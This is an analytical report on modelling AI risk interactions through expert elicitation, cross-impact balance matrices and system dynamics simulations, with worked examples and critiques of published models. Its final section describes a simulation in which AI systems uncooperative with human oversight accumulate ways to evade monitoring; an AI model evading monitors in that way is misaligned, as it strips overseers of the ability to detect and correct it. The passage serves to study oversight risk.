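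This is promising evidence that interviews can find good warning signs, but it comes from only eight forecasters. It doesn't show that their conditional forecasts are accurate, or that they would change their minds as they predicted. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened four of the questions to public forecasting, each paired with the question about extinction. When the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can at least check whether forecasters update as they said they would.

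### Do more questions and more experts help?

Breaking a problem into conditional probabilities helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole, an assumption Gordon calls unproved. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter guesses that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling the steps. The reply concedes that some experts saw little connection between their test task and the attack step they had to estimate.

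In the survey by McCaslin and colleagues, two of the seven superforecasters raised their estimates of the probability of extinction about fourfold after working through the 16 combinations, while the other five didn't change theirs. The exercise may have made the two think harder, but several months of AI news had also passed since their earlier answers, so the survey can't show whether the exercise caused the change.

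A modeller can ask an expert to estimate an outcome's probability directly and also to estimate the probabilities of the factors that drive it. If the expert directly gives a serious incident a 35% chance, but their answers about racing and evaluation imply 20%, the model may be missing a cause of incidents, or the expert may not have thought the direct answer through. Asking the expert about the gap is more useful than averaging the two figures.

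More experts help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure. Experts interviewed soon after the Hugging Face break-in would probably all have the same incident in mind. If each expert's error has a standard deviation σ and any two experts' errors have a correlation ρ, the average of *n* experts has an error of

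σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Suppose each expert's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points. Averaging nine experts reduces the error to 3.3 points if their errors are unrelated, but only to 7.5 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of experts could bring it below 7.1 points. The experts' agreement would make the average look much more precise than it was.

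The five characters in the study by Murray and colleagues are an extreme case, because one language model played them all. They agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which the researchers think may reflect a lack of variety. A modeller would do better to recruit a few people who rely on different evidence, such as an insurer, an incident investigator and someone who tests AI models, and run the model separately with each person's answers. If guaranteeing thorough evaluation beats ending the race under every set of answers, the modeller can rely on that ranking more than on the average probability.

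## Cross-impact balances: finding combinations that sustain themselves

In cross-impact balances (CIB), experts give rough scores, rather than probabilities, for whether each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another. The method uses these scores to find a short list of scenarios that could sustain themselves because their parts support one another. It does not assign probabilities to these scenarios. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed CIB in 2001. Critics of earlier cross-impact methods had objected that expert opinion was too soft a basis for complex calculations, whereas CIB needs only addition and comparison.

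### Scores, sums and consistency

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the algorithm. Experts score only direct effects, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores for one state's effects on all the states of another driver sum to zero, so that whatever promotes one state hinders its alternatives. If experts score the effect of high racing pressure on thin evaluation as +2, they score its effect on thorough evaluation as −2.

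To check a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that its states give to every possible state of each driver. A driver is consistent if none of its other states has a higher total than the one it is in. Write *Cᵢⱼ*(*k*, *l*) for the effect of driver *i* in state *k* on state *l* of driver *j*, and *zᵢ* for the state of driver *i* in the scenario. The scenario is consistent if

Σᵢ *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) ≥ Σᵢ *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*)

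for every driver *j* and every state *l* it could take. If a driver's state ties with an alternative, the scenario is only marginally consistent. Nothing pushes that driver out of its state, but nothing holds it there either.

Only the relative sizes of the influences on the same driver affect which scenarios are consistent. Doubling every score for influences on evaluation, for instance, leaves the same scenarios consistent. Experts should therefore compare the influences on one driver with each other, rather than rank that driver's influences on other drivers.

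### The four drivers

These are the invented scores for the running example. Each row is a cause and each column an effect.

| | High racing | Thin evaluation | Frequent misuse | Tight lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High racing | – | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Thin evaluation | 0 | – | +2 | 0 |
| Frequent misuse | 0 | 0 | – | +3 |
| Tight lockdown | +1 | +1 | −1 | – |

Every sign reverses for the opposite source states (low, thorough, rare, open). A plus here means one state promotes another, so the +2 from high racing to thin evaluation describes the same effect as the minus sign on the arrow from racing to evaluation in the causal loop diagram.

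Of the 16 possible scenarios, the one with high racing, thin evaluation, frequent misuse and tight lockdown passes the test:

| State | Influences | Total | Total for the opposite state |
|---|---|---|---|
| High racing | +1 from lockdown | +1 | −1 |
| Thin evaluation | +2 from racing, +1 from lockdown | +3 | −3 |
| Frequent misuse | +2 from evaluation, −1 from lockdown | +1 | −1 |
| Tight lockdown | +3 from misuse | +3 | −3 |

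The mirror image, with low racing, thorough evaluation, rare misuse and an open regime, also sustains itself. The other 14 combinations do not. For example, if racing is low and the rest stays as in the table, the tight lockdown pushes racing towards high. Thin evaluation also has a total of −2 + 1 = −1, so evaluation should be thorough.

The safe scenario is a consequence of how the effects were scored, not a discovery. Weimer-Jehle proves that when opposite states always have opposite effects, the mirror image of every consistent scenario is also consistent, so the example had to have a safe scenario once it had a dangerous one. Experts who give opposite states opposite scores by habit, without asking whether the effect really reverses, will get good futures as a result of that habit.

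The matrix also shows which uncertain arrows affect the result. The evidence from 2026 left it unclear whether a lockdown makes testing thinner or more thorough. Reversing that score changes neither consistent scenario, because racing has twice the influence on evaluation and always outweighs it. Reversing the effect of lockdown on misuse makes no difference either. Whether a lockdown raises or reduces racing pressure is also disputed, and if a lockdown reduces the pressure, with a score of −1 instead of +1, no scenario is consistent.

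### Adding the disputed effect of misuse on racing

Suppose frequent misuse causes a public backlash that gives −1 to high racing. In the dangerous scenario, this cancels the +1 from lockdown, so the states of racing tie. The same happens in the safe scenario, and both scenarios become marginally consistent.

At −2 there is no consistent scenario at all. Frequent misuse now pushes racing down harder than lockdown pushes it up, so the balancing loop outweighs the reinforcing one. If the analyst keeps updating all four drivers together, 12 of the 16 starting scenarios end up in this cycle:

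| Step | Racing | Evaluation | Misuse | Lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Thin | Frequent | Tight |
| 2 | Low | Thorough | Frequent | Tight |
| 3 | Low | Thorough | Rare | Tight |
| 4 | High | Thorough | Rare | Open |
| 5 | High | Thin | Rare | Open |
| 6 | High | Thin | Frequent | Open |

After step 6, the cycle returns to step 1, which makes a believable story of scandal, caution and forgetting. The other four starting scenarios alternate between two states, which is harder to believe. Steps have no defined duration, so neither cycle is a forecast. Changing one disputed score by two points takes the example from two self-sustaining futures to none, and this is the useful finding.

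### Where the inconsistent scenarios go

A succession rule changes an inconsistent scenario step by step until it reaches a consistent one or starts to repeat itself. Weimer-Jehle describes four:

- Global: change every inconsistent driver at once to its highest-scoring state.
- Incremental: do the same, but move each driver only to a neighbouring state.
- Local: change only the most inconsistent driver.
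- Adiabatic: change only the first inconsistent driver on a list that runs from the fastest to react to the slowest.

The same scenarios are consistent under all four rules. A consistent scenario's basin is the set of starting scenarios that lead to it, and the number of scenarios in that set is the consistent scenario's weight. The basin can differ from rule to rule.

In the example without the disputed effect, under the global rule, lockdown determines racing, racing determines evaluation, evaluation determines misuse, and misuse determines lockdown. A single burst of racing therefore leads to thin evaluation, then frequent misuse, then a tight lockdown, then racing again, and the sequence repeats forever. Fourteen scenarios cycle like this, and the basin of each consistent scenario contains only that scenario.

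If we instead update only the first inconsistent driver at each step, in the order racing, evaluation, misuse, lockdown, each consistent scenario has a basin of eight starting points. Starts with a tight lockdown all lead to the dangerous scenario and those with an open regime all lead to the safe one, because the other three drivers adjust to the lockdown state before lockdown itself can be updated.

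But that order is wrong for this rule. Racing reacts slowest in the example, with a delay of twelve months, so it belongs at the end of the list. With racing there, it determines the outcome instead. Each basin still has eight scenarios, but half of the 16 starting scenarios now end up in the other basin.

A more realistic score can make the rules disagree more. In 2026, governments and developers restricted models without waiting for attacks, so rare misuse may do little to lift a lockdown. Suppose frequent misuse still tightens a lockdown but rare misuse has no effect on it (0 instead of −3). The dangerous scenario is as stable as before, but the safe one becomes marginal. The global rule now sends 15 of the 16 scenarios to the dangerous one, while the original one-at-a-time order still sends eight to the dangerous one and eight to the safe one. An analyst using this matrix could accurately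 report that 94% of starting points lead to danger, or that half do, depending on the rule.

*Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* (2023), by Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues, treats the choice of rule as secondary for this reason. Succession is a tool for finding consistent scenarios, and its creators did not expect it to represent how a real system behaves. A scenario's weight is at most a rough indication of its importance. Schweizer and colleagues also warn that succession makes sense only for changes that can be undone. In a matrix about AI, a state such as "the model's weights are public" would need a rule that stops later steps from reversing it.

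### A model of the whole world

An ambitious recent use of CIB is the *Polycrisis Core Model* from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre that studies how global crises worsen one another. The model divides the world into 11 systems, including the economy, energy, health, violence and information technology. Each system has three to five possible states, for a total of 45. A scenario combines one state from each system, which gives 4.05 million scenarios for 2040.

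*Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.5 of the model, and *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) describes its successor. Both versions have 11 consistent scenarios. One, the "Hope attractor", combines strong democracy, low violence, low inequality and breakthroughs in energy and farming. Another, "Mad Max", is a collapse of states, the economy and the food supply. The remaining nine in version 2.5 are variations on authoritarian decline.

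Homer-Dixon counts 1,832 causal judgements, which is the number of cells in the matrix. The count therefore includes the zeros, and a zero can mean that the team saw no influence, that it was too uncertain to give a score, or that opposing influences cancelled. A zero that records uncertainty shouldn't count as an empirical finding. Each row also has to sum to zero, so its last score follows from the others. That leaves at most 1,382 independent judgements, which is still a lot of work.

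The number of consistent scenarios is also less robust than it looks. In the output of version 2.5, nine of the 11 are only marginally consistent, like the running example at −1. The other two are Mad Max and Hope, and Hope has the larger margin. Some of the 11 are also near-duplicates. Two pairs differ only in how much the planet warms, one pair only in the type of government, and a group of three only in the kind of armed conflict. Merging them leaves six distinct futures. Version 2.5 therefore gives stronger support for the claim that its matrix contains a consistent good scenario than for the exact count of 11.

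The model is of little use for studying AI because it gives information technology only three states: limited, managed and unmanaged rollout. Racing pressure, thin evaluation and a security lockdown would all have to fit into these. A country that tested its models thoroughly and one that kept them secret could both count as "managed". Managed rollout doesn't guarantee a good future, since it also appears in two scenarios of international war in version 2.5.

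### Basins that changed size

Version 2.5 used the global rule. Version 3.0 changes one driver at a time, the most inconsistent one, and only by jumps that the team considers possible. The basins changed a great deal:

| Scenario | Version 2.5 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Illiberal blocs | 585,637 (14%) | 1,674,576 (41%) |
| Mad Max | 539,844 (13%) | 688,451 (17%) |
| Hope | 11,118 (0.3%) | 51,733 (1.3%) |

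The basin of the Hope scenario is almost five times as large in the newer version. This growth cannot be attributed entirely to the new rule, because the matrix also changed. A scenario's total impact score (the sum of the totals for all its states) depends only on the matrix, and Hope's rose from 81 to 85 although its states are the same. *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) reports that by August the model had ten consistent scenarios and the Hope basin had grown to about 67,000.

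Separating the two causes requires running both rules on the same matrix. Schweizer and colleagues did this with a small model of population, income and education that has 27 scenarios. Under the global rule, the only scenario that led to the trap of high population, low income and low education was the trap itself. Under the adiabatic rule, six scenarios led there. The number leading to the best outcome changed little, from 15 to 17. Eight scenarios that cycled under the global rule settled into an end state under the adiabatic rule.

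Cycling probably affected version 2.5 too. Its 11 basins contain about 3.59 million scenarios in total, which leaves about 460,000 outside them. Homer-Dixon and colleagues nevertheless describe succession as taking each inconsistent scenario to its closest consistent one.

The rule matters because the team is now looking for routes into the Hope basin. In version 3.0, one scenario in that basin is only four steps, two social and two material, from the present state of the world. Changing the rule moves the edge of a basin, so this short distance could be an artefact of the rule. The team should check that the same entry point works under several rules before treating it as a target.

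### Are consistent scenarios the most probable futures?

Homer-Dixon and colleagues wrote that the stability of consistent scenarios means "they represent the world's most probable futures". In 2026 presentations, Homer-Dixon more often calls them plausible, which is easier to defend. The claim about probability assumes that the system drifts towards balance and that shocks rarely disturb it. Such a system would spend much of its time in or near consistent scenarios, but CIB doesn't test either assumption.

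The running example at −2 has no consistent scenario, but the world it describes would still be in some state at any given time. Even where consistent scenarios exist, chance events can push the system out of them. Schweizer and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with random ones, in which a driver is more likely, but not certain, to move towards a higher-scoring state. The best outcome stayed stable under most of these rules, but under the most random one it had only a 15% chance of persisting through each step.

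Basin size can't serve as the missing probability. It gives every starting scenario equal weight, including combinations nobody thinks possible, whereas the real world has only one starting point. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the drivers. In the running example with lockdown last in the order, half of the starts lead to the dangerous scenario. If the analyst splits "tight" into two states that behave identically, 16 of 24 starts have a tight lockdown, so the share rises to two-thirds even though nothing in the world has changed.

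*An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) makes a similar leap by linking the scenarios with the largest basins in successive periods into the "most probable" path. Zhao concedes that the weights depend on the succession rule and asks policymakers to choose one. But a rule that reflects how policymakers prefer to act may not describe how the system tends to move.

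Another problem is that a +3 in the Polycrisis Core Model means high confidence that one state promotes another, not a strong effect. Adding the scores can therefore give a small, well-documented effect more weight than a large, poorly documented one. This would be a serious distortion for AI, where the largest effects may be the least studied.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect errors in the scores to be mostly unbiased and therefore to cancel out. Slips may cancel out, but errors from beliefs that the whole team shares, such as a conviction that democracy promotes peace, won't, because they shift many scores in the same direction.

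The team's best defence of the method is its openness. Homer-Dixon argues that system dynamics favours physical processes, which are easy to measure, and that readers need calculus to follow it. Anyone who can add can follow CIB, find a score they disagree with, change it and run the model again. This is a real advantage, and the criticisms above are easy to make because version 2.5 came with its detailed results. But checking all 1,832 scores in the matrix would take more than 150 hours at five minutes each. In April 2026 Homer-Dixon still described publishing the justifications for the scores as a plan. Critics need those justifications more than the arithmetic, because a score of +2 alone doesn't include any reasoning they could dispute.

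### Panels simulated by a language model

Language models could make filling in a matrix much faster. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel chose 15 drivers with three states each and agreed on 1,890 scores. Ross and Ross instructed the panel to argue and dissent before each decision, and the transcripts run to more than 250,000 words. They estimate that this kind of exercise takes days instead of months.

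Their treatment of uncertainty is the part most worth copying. Each score had a confidence level from 1 to 5, which they converted into a standard deviation, from 1.5 points for the least certain scores to 0.2 for the most certain. They then simulated 2025 to 2050 10,000 times, each time drawing new scores around the panel's estimates and adding random shocks.

To apply the same idea to the running example, suppose the best guess for the effect of misuse on racing is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Both consistent scenarios remain consistent if the drawn score is −1 or higher, which happens in about 84% of draws. In the other 16%, neither does. These percentages reflect the modeller's uncertainty about one score, not the probability of either future.

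Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, makes the same distinction in a follow-up that uses the panel's matrix. When the scores were uncertain, 2.8% of 500 runs ended with high emissions, which almost never happened when the scores were fixed. Sampling is useful for finding such outcomes, but the 2.8% means little because Ross made the uncertainty grow sixfold by 2050. By then, the least certain scores have a standard deviation of 9 on a scale from −3 to +3, so most draws land on one extreme or the other. Ross did not run a full sensitivity analysis, and describes this kind of simulation as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" that should not be used to appraise policies as if it had been validated against data.

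A simulated pathway can also look more reasoned than it is. In the pathway that Ross and Ross selected for detailed study, German climate policy tightens in 2045 because of a random transition that the panel had allowed for, not because of the other drivers' influence. Someone who read only the accompanying story could easily miss this.

A bigger concern is the quality of the scores, which Ross and Ross did not compare with those of human experts. One language model wrote all five parts in the debate, so it may contain less independent knowledge than its length suggests. The same may be true of the debate among Murray and colleagues' simulated experts.

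For comparison, the Cascade Institute's researchers explained the Polycrisis Core Model to Claude and had it produce its own matrix, which took eight hours. Homer-Dixon reports that 40% of the scores matched the team's exactly and 86% were within one point. Claude's matrix had six consistent scenarios, five of them bad and one nearly identical to Hope.

Hope's reappearance is mildly encouraging. The agreement on scores is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the scale is close to zero. Two people who picked −1, 0 or +1 at random would match exactly 33% of the time and come within one point 78% of the time. A fairer test would report agreement on the strong scores alone. Claude also used the team's choice of systems and states, and was probably trained on much of the same literature, so it could share the team's blind spots. For now, a simulated panel is a quick way to draft a matrix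 for human experts to correct, or to find the cells where a second opinion differs most.

### What pairwise scores leave out

CIB adds up the effects of pairs of drivers, so the effect of one driver on another can't depend on a third. A lockdown, for instance, may improve evaluation if vetted testers get in and weaken it if they don't. With additive scores, the lockdown shifts the balance for evaluation by the same amount in both cases. An expert who averages the two effects will probably write 0, and the matrix then omits a strong interaction.

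Weimer-Jehle shows that CIB can represent some combined effects, since suitable scores can make a state occur only when two conditions are both present. He also proves that CIB can reproduce any pattern of finite states exactly if the modeller can add auxiliary drivers. In the example, one could replace lockdown with a driver that has three states: open, tight with vetted testers, and tight without them. Each state then has its own effect on evaluation. This makes the matrix larger, and the modeller has to know about the interaction beforehand, so the proof doesn't help with combinations that nobody has thought of.

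Ross and Ross instead added a rule outside the matrix. When public acceptance is high and permits come quickly, the rule raises the effect of fast permits on building the electricity grid by one point. Modellers of AI risk could use the same kind of rule to make racing more damaging to evaluation when outside testers have no access. A few such rules are manageable, but each one makes the results harder to check by hand, and being able to do that was the method's main attraction.

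The scores also have no units and don't represent time. Two attacks and two hundred may both count as "frequent". The matrix can record evaluation as thin or thorough, but not that a backlog of untested models has been growing for a year. It also can't show a lockdown helping at first and doing harm later, because all its scores apply at the same moment.

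## Building a system dynamics simulation

System dynamics calculates every quantity in a model step by step through time, so it can represent a lockdown that helps at first and does harm later. This requires the modeller to specify what accumulates, how fast, and in what units, which a causal map and a cross-impact matrix leave out.

### From arrows to stocks and flows

The modeller begins by sorting the drivers into stocks and flows. If time stopped, one could still measure a stock but not a flow. *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (2025) gives a research project's accumulated knowledge as an example of a stock and its work output as an example of a flow.

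| Driver | Stock or rate? | Possible unit |
|---|---|---|
| Racing pressure | Stock: fear of rivals builds up and fades | Months by which developers expect a rival to beat them |
| Evaluation | Rate | Models tested per month |
| Misuse | Rate | Attacks per month |
| Lockdown | Stock: restrictions stay in force until someone lifts them | Share of customers without access |

Evaluation and misuse are both rates, so something between them has to carry the effect of a poor test forward in time. The causal map has no box for it. A natural choice is the number of open weaknesses, meaning dangerous abilities or gaps in safeguards that testers missed and developers haven't yet fixed. Poor testing adds to this stock, fixes drain it, and attackers exploit what is left:

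change in open weaknesses per month = models released × weaknesses missed per model − share fixed × open weaknesses

attacks per month = attacks per weakness × open weaknesses × share that get past the lockdown

The next step is to set the parameters. In this invented case, developers release four models a month, testers miss one weakness per model, and developers fix 10% of the open weaknesses each month. The stock of open weaknesses is steady at 40, because developers then fix four a month, as many as they add. If each open weakness leads to 0.05 attacks a month, there are two attacks a month at that level.

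In a real model, the number of releases could come from public records and the share of weaknesses fixed from developers' repair logs. The number of missed weaknesses is harder to measure. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability*, a simulation study from a non-profit research group, recommends retesting old models with newer methods, which would give a late estimate of what the original tests missed. The modeller would have to ask experts about the remaining parameters.

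### Running the example

Suppose a government imposes a lockdown at month 0. From month 1, the lockdown stops 40% of attacks. At month 6, outside testers lose their access, and testing then misses two weaknesses per model instead of one. The first run holds racing pressure constant for simplicity.

| Month | Open weaknesses | Attacks per month | Total attacks | Total without lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
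| 6 | 40 | 1.2 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 | 58 | 1.7 | 17 | 24 |
| 24 | 73 | 2.2 | 41 | 48 |
| 36 | 78 | 2.3 | 69 | 72 |
| 48 | 79 | 2.4 | 97 | 96 |

The monthly number of attacks passes its old level at month 17, but the cumulative total stays below what it would have been without a lockdown until about month 45. The policy is therefore a small success over three years, the period used in the running example, but a small failure over four.

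The stock also replaces one of the delays in the causal map, where worse evaluation took six months to affect misuse. In the simulation, misuse starts to rise as soon as evaluation gets worse, but takes about seven months to get halfway to its new level. This is more realistic than no effect for six months and then the full effect.

In the long run, this lockdown reduces attacks only if 0.6 times the number of weaknesses missed per model is less than one, which means fewer than about 1.7 missed weaknesses per model. How fast developers fix weaknesses affects when the harm appears, but not this limit. So the most useful thing to learn about the lockdown is how much it weakens testing, if at all.

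### Tests for a model

A computer will run a badly built model without reporting an error, so the modeller has to look for faults. One quick check is whether the units in each equation match. Four models a month times one weakness per model gives four weaknesses a month, which is the right unit for a flow into a stock of weaknesses. An equation that added attacks directly to weaknesses would fail this check because the two have different units.

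An extreme-condition test gives the model inputs far outside the normal range. In the example, if developers release nothing, open weaknesses and attacks both fade away, as they should. But a million open weaknesses would produce 50,000 attacks a month, probably more than the available attackers could carry out. The attack equation needs an upper limit before anyone uses it to study a bad scenario.

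The computer calculates the model in time steps, and steps that are too long can create behaviour that isn't in the equations. Suppose developers take 12 days on average to fix a weakness, which is a rate of 2.5 per month, and the computer calculates one month at a time. Starting from 40 weaknesses, it adds four new ones and subtracts 100 (2.5 × 40), which leaves −56. The next results are 88 and −128. The equation describes a smooth fall to 1.6 weaknesses. Running the model again with a much shorter step reveals the error.

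Wakeland and Hoarfrost, in *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models*, measured how long such tests take and judged how much they help. They applied 12 tests recommended by John Sterman, a system dynamics researcher at MIT, to a published model of pressure inside the skull after a brain injury. These are seven of them:

| Test | What it asks | Hours | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
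| Time step | Do shorter steps change the result? | Under 1 | High |
| Units | Do the units match in every equation? | 1 | Moderate |
| Family member | Does the model work for a similar case? | 2 | High |
| Parameters | Does each value have a real-world meaning? | 5 | High |
| Extreme conditions | Do extreme values produce nonsense? | 9 | High |
| Past behaviour | Does the model reproduce what happened? | 12 | High |
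| Sensitivity | Do plausible changes alter the conclusions? | 37 | Moderate |

The sensitivity analysis took more than a third of the total time and led to no changes in the model. Testing the model under extreme conditions gave the researchers more insight in a quarter of the time, because it showed where the model stopped working. The researchers checked the units late, but still found that some conversion factors were missing and some scaling factors had no real-world meaning.

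The researchers judged these benefits themselves, from a single model that one of them had helped to build. Sensitivity analysis is probably more useful for AI than they found it to be. Nobody has measured how many dangerous abilities testers miss, whereas doctors can measure blood pressure, so a plausible change in a parameter is more likely to reverse a conclusion about AI.

Two models can fit the same historical data and disagree about the effects of a new policy, so matching past data isn't enough to justify confidence in a model. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, argues that confidence has to come from many different tests, and that no responsible modeller would be satisfied with only one.

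### A model for pausing AI

In 2026, a small team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built the system dynamics model closest to the subject of AI risk interactions. It simulates how AI's harms might lead to regulation that limits AI development. The team used Insight Maker, a tool for drawing and running simulations, and made the main parameters adjustable so that activists and policymakers could try their own assumptions.

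The model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technology and the market. It feeds "Perception", which covers present harms and expected future ones. Perception feeds "Response", where public concern, activism and industry lobbying shape regulation. Regulation then acts back on Reality. The main loops are:

- More capable AI speeds up AI research, which is a reinforcing loop.
- Safety research benefits from more capable AI, but has to compete with capabilities work.
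- Harm leads to public grievance, then to regulation, which slows AI development. This is the main balancing loop.
- Activism speeds up the step from harm to regulation, and vested interests obstruct it.

The team began with short causal stories in plain English. Half the team looked for evidence for and against each story while the others drew maps. They wrote equations only after that. Starting in the software had produced detailed pieces that didn't fit together. They added a variable only if it completed an important loop, and broke it into parts only if its behaviour mattered to the whole and differed from what they saw in the real world.

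Every quantity runs from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions break down. A common scale keeps the equations short, but it also prevents modellers from checking that the units are consistent. An equation can subtract 0.4 units of regulation from 0.6 units of capability even if nobody has specified how much regulation offsets a given amount of capability. The scale also represents incidents as a smooth rate, although the team acknowledge that public anger tends to follow unpredictable major events.

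Their main finding is that the path from a harmful capability to a law has many steps, each of which takes time and loses some of the pressure. If five steps each pass on 80% of the pressure, only 33% arrives. The team conclude that a law requiring transparency might matter more than it seems, if it shortens the government's response to the next incident. A step that amplifies the pressure would be even better, such as politicians acting before voters demand it.

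These conclusions are sensible, but they come mainly from the diagram. The team lacked the time and suitable tools to do a sensitivity analysis, which they call the natural next step. They also write that results that depend on precise settings would be a sign of a modelling error. Until someone does a sensitivity analysis, we can't use the model to judge whether faster responses matter more than, say, weaker lobbying.

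A common objection to this kind of model is that it creates false certainty, because giving a poorly understood idea such as public grievance a value of 0.37 makes it look like something people know how to measure. The team reply that building the model made them less certain. Having to make their assumptions precise enough to calculate with made them uncomfortable with ones they had never examined, and they kept finding more things they didn't know. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* similarly defends simulation as a way to find a policy's side effects before anyone adopts it, not as a forecast.

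The reply is convincing about the people who build a model but much less so about those who only see its graphs. A policymaker who moves a slider and watches the graph change hasn't experienced that discomfort. The team also revised the model's logic whenever it gave an implausible result. That is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but it means a plausible graph is no evidence for the model, because the team would have kept changing the model until the graph looked plausible.

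### When a limit can stop growth

The team also built a much smaller model of a capacity that feeds its own growth and a limiter that responds to it. They report that capacity levels off only if the limiter responds to the gap between the two faster than capacity accelerates. These equations, which are this report's reconstruction and may differ from the team's own, reproduce that behaviour:

d*K*/d*t* = *a*(*K* − *L*)
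d*L*/d*t* = *c*(*K* − *L*)

*K* is capacity and *L* is the limiter, and both must be in the same unit for *K* − *L* to be meaningful. For example, *K* could be the computing power that developers use for AI research, and *L* the computing power that regulators can supervise. The gap *K* − *L* is then unsupervised computing power, which drives growth at rate *a* and regulation at rate *c*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows how the gap changes:

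d(*K* − *L*)/d*t* = (*a* − *c*)(*K* − *L*)

So the gap grows exponentially if *a* is larger than *c*, and shrinks exponentially if *c* is larger. Adding up the growth that the gap causes gives the capacity at time *t*:

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ + *a*(*K*₀ − *L*₀) × (e^((*a*−*c*)*t*) − 1)/(*a* − *c*)

If the two rates are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows in a straight line. With *K* = 1 and *L* = 0 at the start, and *a* = 0.5 per year:

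| *c* (per year) | *K* after 8 years | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.8 | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 5 | Straight line |
| 1 | 2 | Levels off |

The team describe these three patterns and say that the other variables affect only the timing and the level at which growth stops. This matches the equations. When *c* is larger than *a*, capacity settles at *K*₀ + (*K*₀ − *L*₀)/(*c*/*a* − 1), which depends on the starting values and the ratio of the rates. Doubling both rates halves the time capacity takes to reach this level.

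In these equations, a limiter that starts far behind can still catch up, however fast capacity grows, as long as it responds faster. This result is perhaps too encouraging for regulators, because the equations assume that the limiter responds to the current gap without delay.

### What a delay does

Suppose instead that the limiter responds to the gap as it was *τ* years ago. This extension and its results are this report's own calculation, not the team's. The gap now changes at the rate

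d*G*/d*t* = *aG*(*t*) − *cG*(*t* − *τ*),

where *G* is *K* − *L*. A short delay makes little difference, but with a long one the limiter keeps tightening after the gap has closed, then keeps loosening after it has opened again. On the boundary between the two kinds of behaviour, the gap swings back and forth by a constant amount. Putting a swing of frequency *ω* into the equation gives cos(*ωτ*) = *a*/*c* and *ω* = √(*c*² − *a*²), so the longest delay the system can tolerate is

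*τ* = arccos(*a*/*c*) / √(*c*² − *a*²).

For *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, this is 1.047/0.866, or about 1.2 years. In the next table, the gap first opens at time zero.

| Delay | Highest capacity | Time of first peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | No peak | Approaches 2 smoothly |
| 1 year | 2.6 | 2.9 years | Shrinking swings around 2 |
| 2 years | 5.8 at the first peak | 4.9 years | Growing swings |

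With a two-year delay, capacity falls to zero after about 7.4 years and then turns negative. An extreme-condition test should catch this. It happens because, in the first equation, a limiter larger than capacity makes the gap negative, so capacity shrinks. Some shrinking is realistic, since a government can shut down data centres, but computing power cannot fall below zero.

If neither capacity nor the limiter can fall, the swings disappear, but capacity stays at 5.8 permanently instead of settling at 2. The growing swings depended on an unrealistic equation, but the overshoot occurs even without it.

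Strengthening the response doesn't make up for its delay. If *c* rose from 1 to 2, capacity would settle at 1.3 without a delay, but the longest tolerable delay would fall from 1.2 years to 0.7. With a delay, the speed of growth affects stability as well as timing. If *c* stays at 1, doubling both rates cuts the tolerable delay to 0.6 years, so a one-year delay that was harmless at the original rates causes growing swings.

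This result gives some support to the AI Safety Camp team's argument for shortening the path from incident to law. Five steps of three months each take 1.25 years, just over the limit in the first case, and removing one step shortens this to a year. The government responses of 2026 took from three days to about four months, which would be fast enough in this model. However, the rates *a* and *c* are invented, and real growth could be faster.

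In reinforcing loops, by contrast, delays slow growth. In some models of AI that speeds up AI research, progress becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that in one such model, any fixed delay between finding an idea and using it prevents this, although growth is still faster than exponential if the feedback is strong enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a similar result for fixed delays, but finds that progress can still become infinite if the time around the loop shrinks towards zero quickly enough. A modeller who leaves out delays may therefore overstate both the speed of AI progress and the ability of regulation to contain it.

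### Simulations where monitoring or rules respond

Several other recent simulations include some kind of safety response. EleutherAI's model covers the AI systems that help build the next generation of AI. It divides their work into two pools, one cooperative with human oversight and the other not. Cooperative systems and people add to a stock of monitoring coverage, while uncooperative systems add to a stock of ways to evade it. The share of misbehaviour that monitors can observe is

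coverage / (coverage + evasion).

Uncooperative work therefore weakens monitoring, which lets through more uncooperative work. This is a reinforcing loop like the one between misuse, lockdown and evaluation. With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25%, but it stays just under 10% if cooperative systems accidentally produce uncooperative ones at half the estimated rate.

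Unlike the AI Safety Camp team, EleutherAI drew many sets of parameters from wide ranges and ran the model with each. Both success and failure were plausible, which is more informative than the 25% alone. Among the runs that ended with an uncooperative share above 20%, a quarter had crossed that level within about five months of the point when AI contributed as much as people to AI development, which would leave a slow government little time to respond.

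But no government acts in the model. Even if monitors observe a huge increase in misbehaviour, nobody moves money or staff from building AI to controlling it. The 25% is therefore an estimate of what happens if policy stays the same. The model also treats all of today's misbehaviour as the kind that reproduces itself in later systems, which EleutherAI acknowledges is not yet true.

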